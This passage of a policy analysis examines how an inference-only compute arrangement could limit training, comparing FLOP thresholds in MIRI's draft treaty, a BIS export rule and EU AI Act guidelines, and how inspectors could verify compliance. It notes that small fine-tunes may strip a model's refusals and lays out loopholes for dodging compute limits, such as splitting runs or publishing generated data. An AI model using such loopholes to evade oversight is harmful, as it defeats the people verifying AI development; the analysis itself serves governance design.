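Summaries of clinical notes are a harder case. A strong model with a few good examples in its prompt may write them well, or it may make mistakes with local abbreviations and drug names. Finding out requires a comparison. If training is necessary, the provider may be unable to do it because the notes have to stay with the ministry. Training an adapter would be enough and would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

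Retrieval suits farmers' questions about planting dates or fertiliser, because an agriculture ministry can store its own advice and revise it every season. Recognising a crop disease from a photo may require training if general models don't know the local varieties. Training an image model that has 86 million weights and splits each photo into 200 pieces would take 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for ten passes over 50,000 photos. An H100 running at its rated speed would finish in less than a minute.

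Weather forecasting needs its own trained models, but a recipient rarely has to train the global one. Much of the historical data is public, so the provider or an international weather centre can do the training and share the weights. The recipient may still want to train a network to correct the forecasts with readings from its own stations. Training a network with 10 million weights on ten passes through 20 years of hourly readings from 500 stations would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an ordinary office computer could do in a day or two.

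Applying the necessity test strictly would rule out the crop and weather jobs because the provider could do them. But there is no point in rejecting jobs that the recipient can run on a desktop computer. The agreement could skip the test for jobs below 10¹⁷ FLOP unless they involve a general language model, because even a very small fine-tune may weaken such a model's refusals.

### Small models and safety evaluation

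A clinic without a dependable connection can't rely on a model in a distant data centre, so it needs one that runs on its own computer. Dennis and Manning report that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which only 12% of rural residents had access. The smallest Hebrew model is about 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on many laptops, and *Lius*'s developers used an 8-gigabyte graphics card for some of their evaluation and inference.

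Small models benefit a good deal from training. The smallest Hebrew model gained 8.2 points on the Hebrew tests, and the middle one, with 12 billion weights, gained 12.8. The clinic couldn't run a larger model instead. But the provider can train a small model on public text and let the recipient download it, so this use usually fails the third condition. The recipient needs to do the training only if the model has to learn from private data.

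Safety evaluation mostly means running a model and studying its answers. A ministry that wants to know whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests in the national language needs native speakers and a lot of inference. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that countries invest in local evaluation and auditing before they adopt AI systems as public goods, and most of that work would be allowed even under a complete ban on training.

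The exception is a test of what a model could do after someone has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. This test requires training, and the resulting model may be dangerous. The provider can run the test, but it would be judging its own model, and recipients may not trust the result. A joint team working on the provider's machines could address both concerns by letting the recipient's experts choose the tests and see the results without taking a copy of the weights.

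The table applies the second and third conditions of the necessity test to each use, on the assumption that the benefit is real. The recipient would have to demonstrate that benefit case by case.

| Use | Least training | FLOP | Does another method come close? | Could the provider train instead? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-service assistant in a well-supported language | None | 0 | Yes, prompts and retrieval | Not relevant | Not necessary |
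| Text in a poorly supported language | Continued pretraining or fine-tuning | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²² | Depends on the language | Yes, if it can get the text and run many attempts | Necessary for some languages |
| Speech in such a language | Fine-tuning a recogniser | 5 × 10¹⁸ | No | Yes, except for private recordings | Necessary for private recordings |
| Summaries of clinical notes | Adapter | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | Unknown until tested | No, if the notes must stay | Test prompting first |
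| Drug doses | None | 0 | Yes, ordinary software | Not relevant | Not necessary |
| Crop diseases from photos | Fine-tuning a small image model | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Unknown until tested | Yes | Too small to refuse |
| Local weather corrections | Training a small network | 5 × 10¹⁶ | No | Yes | Too small to refuse |
| Model for offline use | Continued pretraining of a small model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | No | Yes, on public text | Necessary only for private data |
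| Testing refusals | None | 0 | Yes, inference is enough | Not relevant | Not necessary |
| Testing for the worst case | Fine-tuning | Varies | No | Yes, but it would judge its own model | Joint team |

The large Hebrew model needed the most compute of any entry in the table, but less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute for Grok 4. A provider worried about a new frontier model can therefore allow everything in the table with very little risk. A provider worried about stronger versions of existing models has more to check, though the Hebrew results are somewhat reassuring. The large model's average on three English tests of common sense and school science fell from 76.1 to 74.8. These tests don't measure dangerous abilities, so the provider would still need its own tests for those.

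### Who grants exemptions

Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues, lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto an exemption. The Council also appoints the Director-General and can recall them.

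A carve-out can create a presumption that the Technical Body will approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would otherwise need individual approval. It can also allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight. Article IV doesn't say whether a carve-out can also lift the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. That limit would apply to a very large language project built on an old model.

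Few of the uses in the table would need this procedure, because the treaty lets states train below 10²² FLOP without permission. The large Hebrew model is the exception. Scher and colleagues don't name language adaptation among their examples, so the model's developers would have to persuade the Director-General that it is safe or seek approval for the run from American and Chinese inspectors.

A literal inference-only ban has no such free zone, so every training job in the table would need an exemption, including the minute-long ones. It would then matter far more who grants exemptions. The draft treaty gives other states no vote on them, although the Council may invite some of those states to join its debates. A ministry that needs the consent of two foreign governments to teach a model its national language has the kind of dependence that Dennis and Manning warn about.

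The agreement could include the common exemptions. For example, it could allow a recipient to adapt an approved starting model to any listed language, using up to a fixed number of FLOP, once the recipient has filed a comparison of this training with prompting and retrieval. The provider could object only within a set time and on stated grounds, such as a failed safety test. A panel that includes recipient states could decide unusual requests case by case.

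## Compute thresholds and how operations are counted

Most of the exemptions suggested so far include a limit in FLOP. The parties have to choose the limit and agree on what counts towards it. Three existing texts set limits on the further training of a finished model. For the same model, these limits differ by a factor of 250 because the drafters had different aims.

### What the three thresholds are for

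MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence while letting the world have the most advanced AI that is safe. Its draft treaty would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, require reports and approval for those up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and ban larger ones. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, regardless of the compute used to train them, and could post-train them up to that limit.

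*Article IV*, an online version of the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, explains how reporting would work. Before the run, the state gives the treaty's agency all its training code, an estimate of total FLOP, and supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the state may go ahead. The agency can extend this period repeatedly, though the state can appeal against excessive delays. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Exemptions in this version need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, whereas Scher and colleagues' version lets any one member veto them.

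The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a narrower aim: to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from hostile states and terrorists. Entry 4E091 in the US export list covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse except for a short list of allies. BIS did not control published weights. It also exempted models derived from published ones, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. That figure appears to be the number of operations needed to match the best published model. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

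On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the head of the agency told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS was slower to rescind it formally. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a new final rule to White House reviewers in February 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the earlier rule, but withdrew the new one in March.

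The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model, because the Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly.

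If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed figure of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP and adds duties for these models, such as safety evaluations and incident reports.

The guidelines aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and planned to impose fines from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original July 2025 text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act apply from 27 July 2026 and announces new guidance on general-purpose models. The one-third figure may therefore have changed.

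### One model under three rules

The 70-billion-weight model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The table shows how much further training the ministry could do before reaching each limit, assuming the original weights are public. The fourth column shows how many times the ministry could repeat its fine-tune on 100 million tokens of clinical notes.

| Text | Limit in FLOP | Tokens | Ministry's fine-tunes | What happens above the limit |
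| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 1 × 10²³ | 240 billion | 2,400 | The training is illegal |
| Commission's guidelines | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 50,000 | The ministry may take on a provider's duties |
| BIS's export rule | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 60 trillion | 600,000 | The model loses an exemption from export control |

BIS's 25% figure makes no difference here. If BIS meant a quarter of the original model's compute, that is only 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If it meant a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, the figure matters only once matching that model takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

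Losing the exemption wouldn't bring the model under export control, because its total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁶ at which control began. To reach that threshold, the ministry would need about 15 times the compute of the original pretraining.

The Commission's fixed figures can also give a very different limit from its one-third test. If the ministry could not estimate the original compute, its limit would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, only four times the compute of the national-language job.

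### Why a regulatory trigger makes a poor ban

A company that passes the Commission's limit may still train its model, but it has to write documentation and, for the most powerful models, manage the risks. If the limit is too high, the original provider still has duties and the Commission can designate a dangerous model individually. If it is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Neither mistake does much harm, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. An inference-only arrangement that used the same limit would prohibit almost nothing that recipients are likely to do.

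The Commission also made its limit relative to the original model's training compute, because a fixed limit would be stricter for companies that modify large models, which take more compute to train on the same text. In a ban, however, a relative limit gives the largest allowance to the recipient with the strongest starting model. A third of the compute used to train Grok 4 is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to pretrain the 70-billion-weight model 26 times.

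BIS's limit is even less suitable because it determines which weights exporters need to protect from theft and diversion, and has nothing to do with whether anyone may train a model. BIS expected most countries to train their own models, and wrote that its chip allocations would let them develop any model short of the frontier. It described the extra training it allowed on published models as "relatively small", although the limit is four times the compute used to pretrain the example model. Because BIS exempted published weights, a recipient under a ban copied from its rule could train a model of any size and make it lawful by publishing it.

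Of the three sets of limits, only MIRI's are written as a ban, so they are a better starting point. But MIRI set them to prevent superintelligence, and they leave training runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, which is far more compute than anyone needs to train away a model's refusals.

### One run or a running total

MIRI limits the compute used in each training run, while BIS and the Commission add up the compute that has gone into a model. BIS counts pretraining and everything after it. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run, and treats all later work on it by the same company as part of the same model.

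If a limit applies to each run separately, a recipient can stay under it by dividing the work. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each comply with MIRI's limit, although they total 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the total compute used across all runs doesn't work with MIRI's numbers either, because training the 70-billion-weight model already took six times as much compute as MIRI would allow for a new model. Under that rule, even the ministry's fine-tune on clinical notes would be illegal.

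Counting only the training operations the recipient adds is better for an inference-only arrangement. One limit would apply to each model, and the yearly limit suggested earlier would apply to all training on the shared chips.

When a developer merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission adds up the compute that went into them. Suppose the ministry averages the weights of its clinical and national-language versions of the same model. The total is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the ministry counts their shared pretraining once, and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if it counts that compute twice. At the higher total, the law presumes that the merged model poses a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which count is correct. In its provision on generated data, BIS ruled out counting any training operation more than once.

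### Estimating the number of operations

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute in two ways. They can calculate it from the model and the data, usually with the 6N rule, or from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips (not weights), L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If the ministry's fine-tune on clinical notes keeps 16 H100s busy for two hours at 40% of their rated speed, the formula gives

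16 × 7,200 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The 6N rule gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the two methods agree within 10%. But someone who assumed the chips ran at full speed would get 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 10²⁰ FLOP suggested earlier as a limit for adapters.

The two methods can also disagree because engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. This can add about 2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N, an increase of a third. The Commission excludes the repeated work from the total, but an estimate from chip activity includes it unless someone corrects for it.

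The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. That is a wide margin for a ban, because a run estimated at 9 × 10²³ FLOP might use 1.2 × 10²⁴. To be sure of staying below 10²⁴, engineers would have to plan for no more than 7.7 × 10²³. The Commission also expects developers to estimate compute before a large run begins and to keep checking the estimate during training, which would suit an inference-only arrangement too.

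The number format matters because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, while BIS's measure of chip performance counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. BIS's weighting makes sense for comparing chips, but in a limit on training it would let engineers halve their total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, even if they trained the same model on the same text. Equal counting is therefore safer, although anyone who estimates FLOP from chip time has to know which format the engineers used.

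The term "floating-point operation" also leaves a loophole. Some chips can do much of the arithmetic with whole numbers, and a recipient's lawyer could argue that those operations don't count. BIS avoided this in 4E091 by defining operations as "mathematical operations".

### Text that models write

A developer can use a model to generate training data for another model or for the same one. Generating the data takes only forward passes, so a count limited to weight updates omits that compute. The European Commission counts it towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unless the data are public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to choose the 10.

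Suppose the ministry has its 70-billion-weight model generate 10 billion tokens of answers, then trains the model on the best billion. Training takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and generating the answers takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so counting both gives more than four times the figure for training alone.

The same logic applies to rollouts in reinforcement learning, which a model also generates for its own training. However, for models without systemic risk, such as the 70-billion-weight model, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. In the earlier example with a billion tokens of rollouts, the ministry would probably count 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP towards the one-third test and 5.6 × 10²⁰ towards the threshold for systemic risk.

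BIS counted generated data only if it made up a large part of the training. Its provision worked like this:

1. The developer checks whether more than 10% of the model's training operations used unpublished data from a single data-generating model. Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants count as the same model, so spreading the work over many copies doesn't help.
2. If so, the developer adds the operations that this model used to write the data.
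3. If the weights of the data-generating model are also unpublished, the developer adds the operations that trained it.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model is closed and is trained on the answers of a closed frontier model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 10% is a share of total training compute, including the original pretraining, so the ministry could train on almost 1.7 trillion tokens of these answers before the provision applied. The model's total would then be 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next batch of answers would add the frontier model's training compute, raising the total to more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the level at which export control began.

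The Commission, by contrast, never counts the compute that trained the model being copied. This is too lenient for a ban, since a model can gain a lot from a stronger one's answers, as DeepSeek's small reasoning models did. But if the parties always added the frontier model's compute, the ministry couldn't train on even a few hundred of that model's answers. The parties would do better to leave that compute out of the total and list the models allowed to generate training data, as they would list approved starting models.

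The Commission excludes publicly accessible generated data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text, and BIS's provision covers only unpublished data. A recipient could therefore generate data on the shared chips, publish it and train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. An inference-only arrangement can close this gap by counting that compute whenever the recipient generates data on the shared chips for training, whether or not it publishes the data.

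### Failed runs, scoring models and tests

Suppose the ministry's engineers try five learning rates for the national-language job and keep the best model. Each attempt takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the model they keep takes less than MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, but the five attempts together take more than four times the threshold.

The Commission excludes compute that helps a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with generated data. The four discarded models therefore probably don't count. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of discarded samples, because the engineers needed the four worse models to find the best one. The exclusion also works poorly for a provider that wants to keep others from gaining training skill, because engineers learn a good deal from failed runs.

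Two limits together can treat failed training runs fairly. A limit for each model would count only the training that led to it, so engineers could experiment without their failed runs counting towards it. There would also be a yearly limit that counted every attempt, so the recipient couldn't hide a research programme by calling its runs failures.

The Commission also excludes safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model, and the parties should do the same. Otherwise the ministry would have to choose between testing its model and training it. The Commission's exclusion of models trained to score another model's answers is less useful here, because those models are also trained on the shared chips.

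The table compares the Commission's count for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with BIS's count and with one that would suit an inference-only arrangement.

| Compute used for | BIS | Commission | Inference-only arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Count what the recipient adds |
| Rollouts and other private generated data | Counted if above 10% | Counted, including discarded data | Count |
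| Training the model that wrote the data | Counted if above 10% and its weights are unpublished | Not counted | Don't count, but require approval of that model |
| Training a model that scores answers | Not specified | Not counted | Count |
| Failed experiments | Not specified | Not counted | Count towards the yearly limit only |
| Safety tests | Not specified | Not counted | Don't count |

### How MIRI chose its numbers

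MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't provide the answer, because they forecast how well a model will predict the next token. To set a limit from them, someone would have to work out what a model can actually do at each level of prediction error. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

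MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods and data available before the treaty. Inspectors wouldn't check which methods developers used in runs below the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, so MIRI also has to assume that this would be too little compute even for someone who had secretly found better methods.

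Given this uncertainty, MIRI would rather set the limits too low than too high. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. When MIRI wrote this, AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and methods would improve in the meantime.

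A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, which favours a higher limit, but MIRI gave this little weight. It calculates that 16 H100s, the smallest cluster its treaty would monitor, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at their full rated speed. At that speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Real runs would take longer. MIRI chose the 10²² threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.

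MIRI doesn't separately explain its 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training, so that number has less reasoning behind it than the other two, and it matters most to a recipient who starts from a finished model. A stricter limit for post-training seems reasonable because post-training can start from a model that is already stronger than anyone could legally build from scratch.

### What a compute limit can miss

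MIRI lists the uncertain link between compute and capability as a weakness of its approach, and the Commission's guidelines give examples. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, forecast the weather or play chess. The Commission therefore adds a second criterion, that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It still allows exceptions in both directions. An inference-only arrangement would need similar flexibility, or it might forbid a large weather model while allowing a smaller language model with dangerous skills.

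Methods used after pretraining weaken the link further. DeepSeek, for example, used 101,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero. An H800's full speed is about the same as an H100's, and at that speed the chips would have carried out 3.6 × 10²³ operations. But if they averaged less than 28% of full speed, the run would have stayed below MIRI's limit for post-training. Chips often run far more slowly than that in reinforcement learning, and those used by Khatri and colleagues ran at only about 6% of full speed. MIRI's limit might therefore have allowed the training that turned an ordinary model into one of the first strong reasoning models.

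A recipient can also improve results without training, by running a model longer on a problem or running it many times. MIRI lists this as another uncertainty. An inference-only arrangement can hardly limit this practice, because it supplies compute for inference.

Compute is still a useful measure, because outsiders can check it against the chips and it corresponds closely to cost. MIRI puts the price of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at about a million dollars. Compute works best for a provider worried about the training of a new frontier model, because a prohibited run can then use a hundred or more times as much compute as a permitted one, so errors in the count matter little.

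### How fast a fixed limit loosens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed limit of L FLOP allows a model that would have taken

L × gᵗ

when the parties signed. Faster chips don't change this, because the limit counts operations, not hours or dollars.

MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that g is about 3, and adds that more recent data seem to show a much faster trend. The two higher rates in the table are illustrations, not estimates. The last column shows how long it would take before a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the size of Grok 4's) that used the methods available at the start.

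| Yearly factor | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after one year | After two years | Time to match 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.7 years |

Even at the lowest rate, a limit that looks very cautious at first would permit a model like Grok 4 within six years. This calculation is rough because a small run may not benefit from every improvement that helps a large one, and post-training may not become more efficient at the same rate as pretraining.

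MIRI's proposed treaty would address this problem by also restricting research, and inspectors would check that runs above 10²² FLOP used only methods from before the treaty. If that worked, g would stay close to 1 for those runs. A provider of shared compute can't do the same, because an inference-only arrangement with a few recipients wouldn't stop the rest of the world from publishing better methods, which a recipient could use the next day. If the provider copied MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit without the research restrictions, the limit would be much weaker.

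### Revising the limit

All three texts allow for change. MIRI would let the treaty's technical body modify the thresholds. The Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds to account for better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Act also judges systemic risk by comparing a model with the most advanced ones of its time, rather than with a fixed level of ability.

According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, between the preliminary and final texts. The Commission explains that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits, so they weren't typical of the models the Act is meant to cover.

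BIS instead exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one. The exemption would have grown whenever someone published a stronger model. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the threshold shouldn't fall when algorithms improve. The reasoning behind the exemption is useful for an inference-only arrangement, since preventing a recipient from building a model it can download achieves little. But it would be a mistake for a provider worried about dangerous abilities to promise, as BIS did, never to lower the threshold.

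Such a provider would have to lower its limit over time. At a yearly factor of 3, the limit would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two, and 10²² after a little over four. The ministry's national-language job, at 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, would still be lawful then, but just under the limit. The same progress might also let the ministry adapt a smaller model that had become good enough.

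Recipients also need protection, because a ministry can't reliably plan its services around a limit that the provider can lower at will. The agreement could set the yearly reduction in advance, let a joint panel change the rate if new evidence justifies it, and prevent the limit from falling below 10²² FLOP. Runs that the provider had already approved could finish under the old limit.

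## What each rule requires inspectors to verify

A limit on training, whether fixed or falling, only works if someone can tell when a recipient has exceeded it. Detecting this is easiest when the provider keeps the chips in its own data centre, because the provider's software starts every job. It is harder when the data centre is on the recipient's soil, where the recipient's staff run the machines and the provider sends inspectors. Suppose such a site has 512 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they could run about 25 public services the size of the health ministry's.

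*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, adapts a distinction used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI, a declaration is correct if the jobs it describes really happened and obeyed the rules, and complete if it leaves out no jobs or data centres. Inspectors can show that the ministry runs the model it promised to run by checking correctness alone. To show that nobody ran a forbidden training job, they must also establish completeness, which is much harder.

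A provider that only wants to control the chips it supplied can leave the search for hidden data centres to intelligence agencies, but it still has to confirm that its own chips are where the recipient says they are.

### What inspectors have to establish

Under a total ban, inspectors have to show that no job changed any weights. They can compare the ministry's model file with the original, but a match doesn't show whether other models on the site were changed. They therefore have to account for almost everything the chips did, because at 40% of rated speed the whole site could run the ministry's fine-tune on clinical notes in about three and a half minutes.

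Under a total ban, any sign of training proves a violation, but if adapters are exempt, inspectors expect to find training and must work out whether it was the permitted kind. Registered and unregistered adapters put the chips through the same operations, so inspectors have to check the files to see whether the original model is unchanged and whether the adapter's rank, data and compute match the register. For reinforcement learning on small models, they also need the checker and a record of every rollout.

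A ban on lasting changes requires inspectors to confirm that the server erases temporary weights after each session. If a rule allows a model to learn continuously, inspectors may have no fixed original to compare it with, because such a model has no natural boundary between versions, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observed.

A compute threshold is more forgiving. Inspectors can leave some activity unexplained, provided it is too little for a forbidden run.

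### How much may go unexplained

In a period of t seconds, n chips with a rated speed of p FLOP a second can perform n × p × u × t FLOP, where u is the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose inspectors have confirmed the purpose of all these operations except a share s. The unexplained operations cannot contain a run of T FLOP if s × n × p × u × t is less than T. The share that may go unexplained is therefore at most

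s = T / (n × p × u × t).

In 30 days, the example site can perform

512 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 = 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table applies the formula to MIRI's thresholds and to the illustrative limits suggested earlier for adapters and small models.

| Limit in FLOP | Where it comes from | Time the whole site would need | Share of 30 days' compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | Adapter exemption | 8 minutes | 0.02% |
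| 10²¹ | Small-model exemption | 82 minutes | 0.2% |
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring threshold | 14 hours | 1.9% |
| 10²³ | MIRI's post-training limit | 5.7 days | 19% |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ban on larger runs | 57 days | More than the site can do |

Inspectors have to total compute over a period as long as the longest run the parties want to exclude. The site can't reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but that is only 16% of its yearly capacity, so inspectors need to carry unexplained compute forward from month to month. The yearly budget of 10²² FLOP suggested for nightly updates is stricter still, at 0.16% of the site's yearly capacity.

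These times also depend on the assumed computing speed. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. That gives as many operations per second as 16-bit numbers at the full rated speed. At that rate, the 512-chip site would need 23 days instead of 57. Inspectors who want to be safe should use the faster rate, which lowers the unexplained share they can accept for a run of 10²² FLOP from 1.9% to 0.76%.

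A given threshold also becomes harder to enforce as the site grows. With 5,120 chips, every share in the table would be a tenth as large. For the country with a hundred million heavy users, 10²² FLOP would be about 0.005% of a month's inference. Lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms also makes enforcement harder. If a limit of 10²³ FLOP were cut to a third each year, the share the 512-chip site could leave unexplained would drop from 19% to 2% in two years.

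### Estimating what the chips did

No instrument directly shows how many operations a chip has performed. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve from below 1% to around 90% of their rated speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Their appendix on compute accounting describes three ways to compare what the chips did with what the operator declared.

Inspectors can measure how many hours the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the servers, and compare that with the hours the declared jobs would have taken if they ran efficiently. The result depends heavily on what counts as efficient. Suppose the site ran only chatbots for 30 days, at 30% of rated speed, but inspectors think 40% was achievable. The declared jobs then account for only three-quarters of the site's 369,000 chip-hours. In the remaining quarter, the chips could have done 1.3 × 10²³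 FLOP, more than MIRI would allow for post-training. An honest operator would therefore fail the check because it ran its chatbots inefficiently, which is easy to do when chips generate one token at a time.

Baker and colleagues would reduce such errors by basing the assumption on what good operators achieve in practice and helping recipients run their jobs more efficiently. This help also saves recipients money, but it teaches them some skills, which a few providers may want to avoid.

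Inspectors can also estimate the total number of operations from the power the chips draw. They multiply the energy used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy, then compare the result with the declared jobs. This method suits inference better than training, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory and inference normally doesn't. But the energy needed per operation varies with the number format, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues mention that while training Llama 3, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day. On the example site, a variation of that size is about as large as a whole run of 10²² FLOP.

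Finally, inspectors can check whether the pattern of power use and data traffic over time fits the declared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests letting an inspector review the code once while measuring the chips' power draw. Later, the inspector could compare new power readings with that baseline without seeing the code again. This method would suit a chatbot that runs the same model for months, but each new model would need a new baseline. Scher and Thiergart think that without such a baseline, power readings and similar measurements would not be reliable against a well-resourced state.

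Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, so their conclusions may not hold for 512 chips. They left out small clusters partly because checks on tens of chips would intrude on ordinary consumers, since 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s. That objection does not apply to chips a provider has delivered to a known address, but their other concern, that measurement error can hide a small run, still does.

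### Counting chips and limiting their communication

*Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty, in the version published online by If Anyone Builds It, would require states to accept continuous on-site checks of chip use in every declared cluster. Under the draft, states must declare clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, so the example site would be covered. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors, hardware controls, declarations of workloads and re-running those workloads.

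All of this depends on knowing how many chips there are. Under the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, each state would register the location, type, quantity and interconnections of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. The register supplies n in the formula but doesn't show how the chips were used. By itself, it is enough to verify only a cap on the number of chips, like the one BIS uses for rented compute.

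Restricting communication between chips can rule out some jobs without anyone looking at the code. Scher and Thiergart describe grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each pod and connections between pods that are too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras.

The example site would have four such pods. At 40% of rated speed, one pod would need 228 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 23 days for 10²³, and just over two days for 10²². The ministry's fine-tune would take 14 minutes. Pods of this size therefore help enforce a ban on the largest runs but do little to enforce an adapter rule.

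Smaller pods restrict training more, but they also restrict inference. A pod of eight H100s would need ten years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, its 640 gigabytes of memory can't hold a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which takes up about 670 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. Scher and Thiergart add that tight limits might allow text but not images or video, which would matter to a hospital that wants help reading scans.

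### Re-running declared jobs

With this method, the recipient keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors test samples from it:

1. The operator records each job's model, code, inputs and results.
2. Inspectors choose some entries at random.
3. A separate computer that both sides trust runs those parts again.
4. Inspectors compare the results and add up the chip-hours of the jobs they accept.

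If a share s of the entries is false, the probability that a sample of k entries includes at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

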